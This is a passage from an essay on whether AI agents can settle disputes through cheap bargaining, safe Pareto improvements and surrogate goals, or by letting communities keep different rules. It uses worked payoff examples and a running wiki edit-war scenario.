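The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal without needing regulation. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents could make bargaining that easy. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In *The Coasean singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) likewise expect agents to make it much cheaper to search, negotiate and trade.

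In one of Krier's examples, a family whose child has asthma wants diesel trucks to stay off its street. The family's agent quotes a price for driving through, and a truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. Suppose the family would accept $3 and a detour would cost the trucking company $5. A payment of $4 leaves each side $1 better off, but nobody would spend ten minutes on the phone to arrange it. If agents can make the deal for a cent, people can settle many small grievances they now put up with.

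This assumes that the family has a right to clean air that it can sell. If the company has a right to use the road, the family gets nothing and the truck still drives through, since the family would pay at most about $3 to stop it. Krier accepts that somebody has to assign these rights first, and would leave this to existing law and democratic politics. But when a norm is contested, deciding who has the right is the hardest part, and his proposal leaves it out. Ruth and Desmond disagree about who may decide the order of the units, so neither knows who should pay until somebody settles that.

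Wealth also affects how disputes are settled. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute cheaply because he needs the cash. His remedies include publicly funded agents for people who can't afford one, and giving everyone an equal vote on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog objected that the rich would still have better agents. Krier answers that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But in the experiment with the used Camry, people's instructions affected the price far more than the choice of model did, so giving everyone the same model would not make them equally good at bargaining.

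Deals become harder when many people have to agree. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each has a reason to hold out for more. Krier suggests a club in which owners privately state the least they would accept and all receive a common price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. That works only if an owner's own figure can't set the price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the club charges the developer the highest figure for each home, and the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total. If the third owner claims $40,000, the deal still goes through and she gets $10,000 more than if she had been honest.

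Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim. This would discourage bluffing but hurt a poor owner who truly doesn't want to sell.

With three or more parties, there may be no stable deal. Suppose Ruth, Desmond and Oona have $90 to divide, and any two of them can impose a split. Ruth and Desmond agree on $45 each. Oona then offers Desmond $50 and keeps $40, Ruth offers Oona $45, and so on. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an example of this "endless recontracting", though Coase didn't think such problems undermined his practical point. People would probably get tired and settle, but automated agents might keep going.

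Finally, some people don't want to trade. Desmond may regard an offer of $50 to accept centimetres as an insult. If he takes the money, other editors learn that they can start an edit war and charge to stop it. A wiki that bans unapproved bulk edits avoids this, because Desmond then has no right to make those edits and can't charge for stopping.

Bargaining by agents seems most useful for frequent, minor conflicts, such as those over noise or parking, between people who already accept who has which rights. Agents have bargained over cars and coloured chips in experiments, but there is little evidence that anyone has used them to settle a disputed norm in practice. Agents that negotiate and verify agreements for people are still a research aim at ARIA, a British research funding agency, according to a programme thesis by Obadia (2026).

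### Agreeing on how the agents will fight

People who can't agree on an outcome may still agree on their agents' instructions. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) proposes mediation when people choose and set up their agents, because how well one agent performs often depends on the others.

A safe Pareto improvement is a particularly cautious agreement of this kind. It changes the agents' instructions so that no principal ends up worse off than under the original ones, without anyone having to predict how the agents would have behaved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each sends a delegate, who can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. Bringing an army is better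 whatever the other side does, so by default both delegates bring one. If both demand the desert, there is a war.

The countries could instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. In each pair of payoffs, Aliceland's comes first:

| Delegates' choices | With armies | What delegates are told, without armies | What the countries get, without armies |
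|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries' results also stay the same, except that a war worth −3 to each becomes a harmless clash worth 1.

The false −3 is essential because if the delegates knew that a clash was worth 1, each would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. Both countries would then always get 1, and a country that would otherwise have won 2 by default would be worse off.

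The countries don't need to know how likely a war is. If each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The argument assumes that delegates ignore options that are always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if only the labels differ. The second assumption may fail if context affects their choices. For example, a delegate who knows that no one will die might demand the desert more often, despite the instructions.

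The agreement must also be mutual, visible and binding. A country that secretly brings an army against an unarmed neighbour gets 5, and the neighbour gets −5. Each country's instructions therefore apply only if the other has given matching ones, and each must be able to check the other's. Because Ruth can rewrite her agent's instructions at any time, a third party, such as a wiki's bot approval group, might have to hold the approved versions and block any others.

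It is hard to prove that an agent cares about a goal its principal doesn't share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, suggest promises that people can check afterwards. The two sides first promise what they will do for each outcome of a "token game". They then play the game, for example by writing their choices on paper and revealing them together, so anyone can see whether they keep their word.

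A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), allows payments as well. Its example is a game of chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. By default she never concedes, because she always does better by swerving.

| Choices on paper | Default payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
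|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

No outcome is worth more than 8 in total, so no fixed deal can satisfy both players if each expects to win 5 by daring. Under the agreement, the second player concedes unless "dare" is written on both papers, and the first gives her 3, 4 or 5 of the 8. If "dare" is written on both, a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance that they crash; otherwise they both swerve. This moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, but neither can lose by joining.

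In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build a related idea, the surrogate goal, into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios involving threats. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advert. In the alternative version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. An agent with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. If it refuses and the company burns the money, the restaurant isn't harmed.

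Simply telling a model to behave this way worked poorly. Fine-tuning and a three-step process both worked much better, and the three-step process had the fewest side effects. In that process, a model spotted the substitute threat, translated it into the ordinary one and responded to the translation in a fresh context. The tests used old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats until the researchers told them not to.

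The agents on the gardening wiki could fight their edit war on a copy of the site that nobody reads, with both owners promising to honour the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes a similar idea as "simulated conflict". But an edit war ends when somebody gets tired of it, and nobody would get tired of editing a copy. The agents would have to treat each edit as if it had the same downsides as an edit to the real site, just as the delegates in a simulated conflict treat a harmless clash as war.

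The Center also warns that people may make larger demands if they expect an agreement to protect them from the consequences. They may disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, each player would choose to take part. The Center wants to test how far those assumptions hold.

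Such agreements suit a few principals who face a damaging fight and can verify each other's promises. They don't make the result fair, since whoever would have won by default still wins. Outside research, nobody seems to have used one to restrain software agents. The Center cites single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

### Living with two rules

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would agree on ethics even with unlimited time and information. They compare society to a patchwork quilt of communities with different rules, held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People can accept a ruling they dislike if they think the procedure was valid. For AI, they recommend letting communities shape the rules of the systems they use, within wider limits, and dividing authority among users, companies and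 regulators.

People may also become more tolerant without changing their minds. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people for divisive online conversations and gave one person in each pair an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. Both people became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views, but their own positions stayed the same.

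The gardening wiki could store each distance once and let readers choose which unit comes first. Wikipedia's old date links did something similar for logged-in readers. If that is too much work, each page could carry a tag that sets the order of its units, and an agent could follow 400 tags as easily as one rule. The agents would then have nothing to revert, although Ruth and Desmond would still disagree.

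Unlike the other approaches, this one has clearly worked outside the laboratory, at least in small disputes. For example, an opt-out list settled the dispute over HagermanBot's signatures.

Two rules can't coexist when one community's choice affects everyone else, as with speed limits or the choice of language for a shared program. Leibo and colleagues discuss a baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, where one group's rule directly affects an outsider. They also accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. If two pages give different dilutions for the same weedkiller, a gardener needs to know which is right, regardless of which community wrote it.

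Somebody then has to decide, by a vote or a ruling, as Wikipedia's editors did before they let a bot remove the date links. The decision also has to last, which is harder when the losing side has an agent that can ask for a new vote every day. The wiki could refuse to reopen a question for a year unless somebody brings a new argument, much as courts can restrict people who keep filing the same claim.
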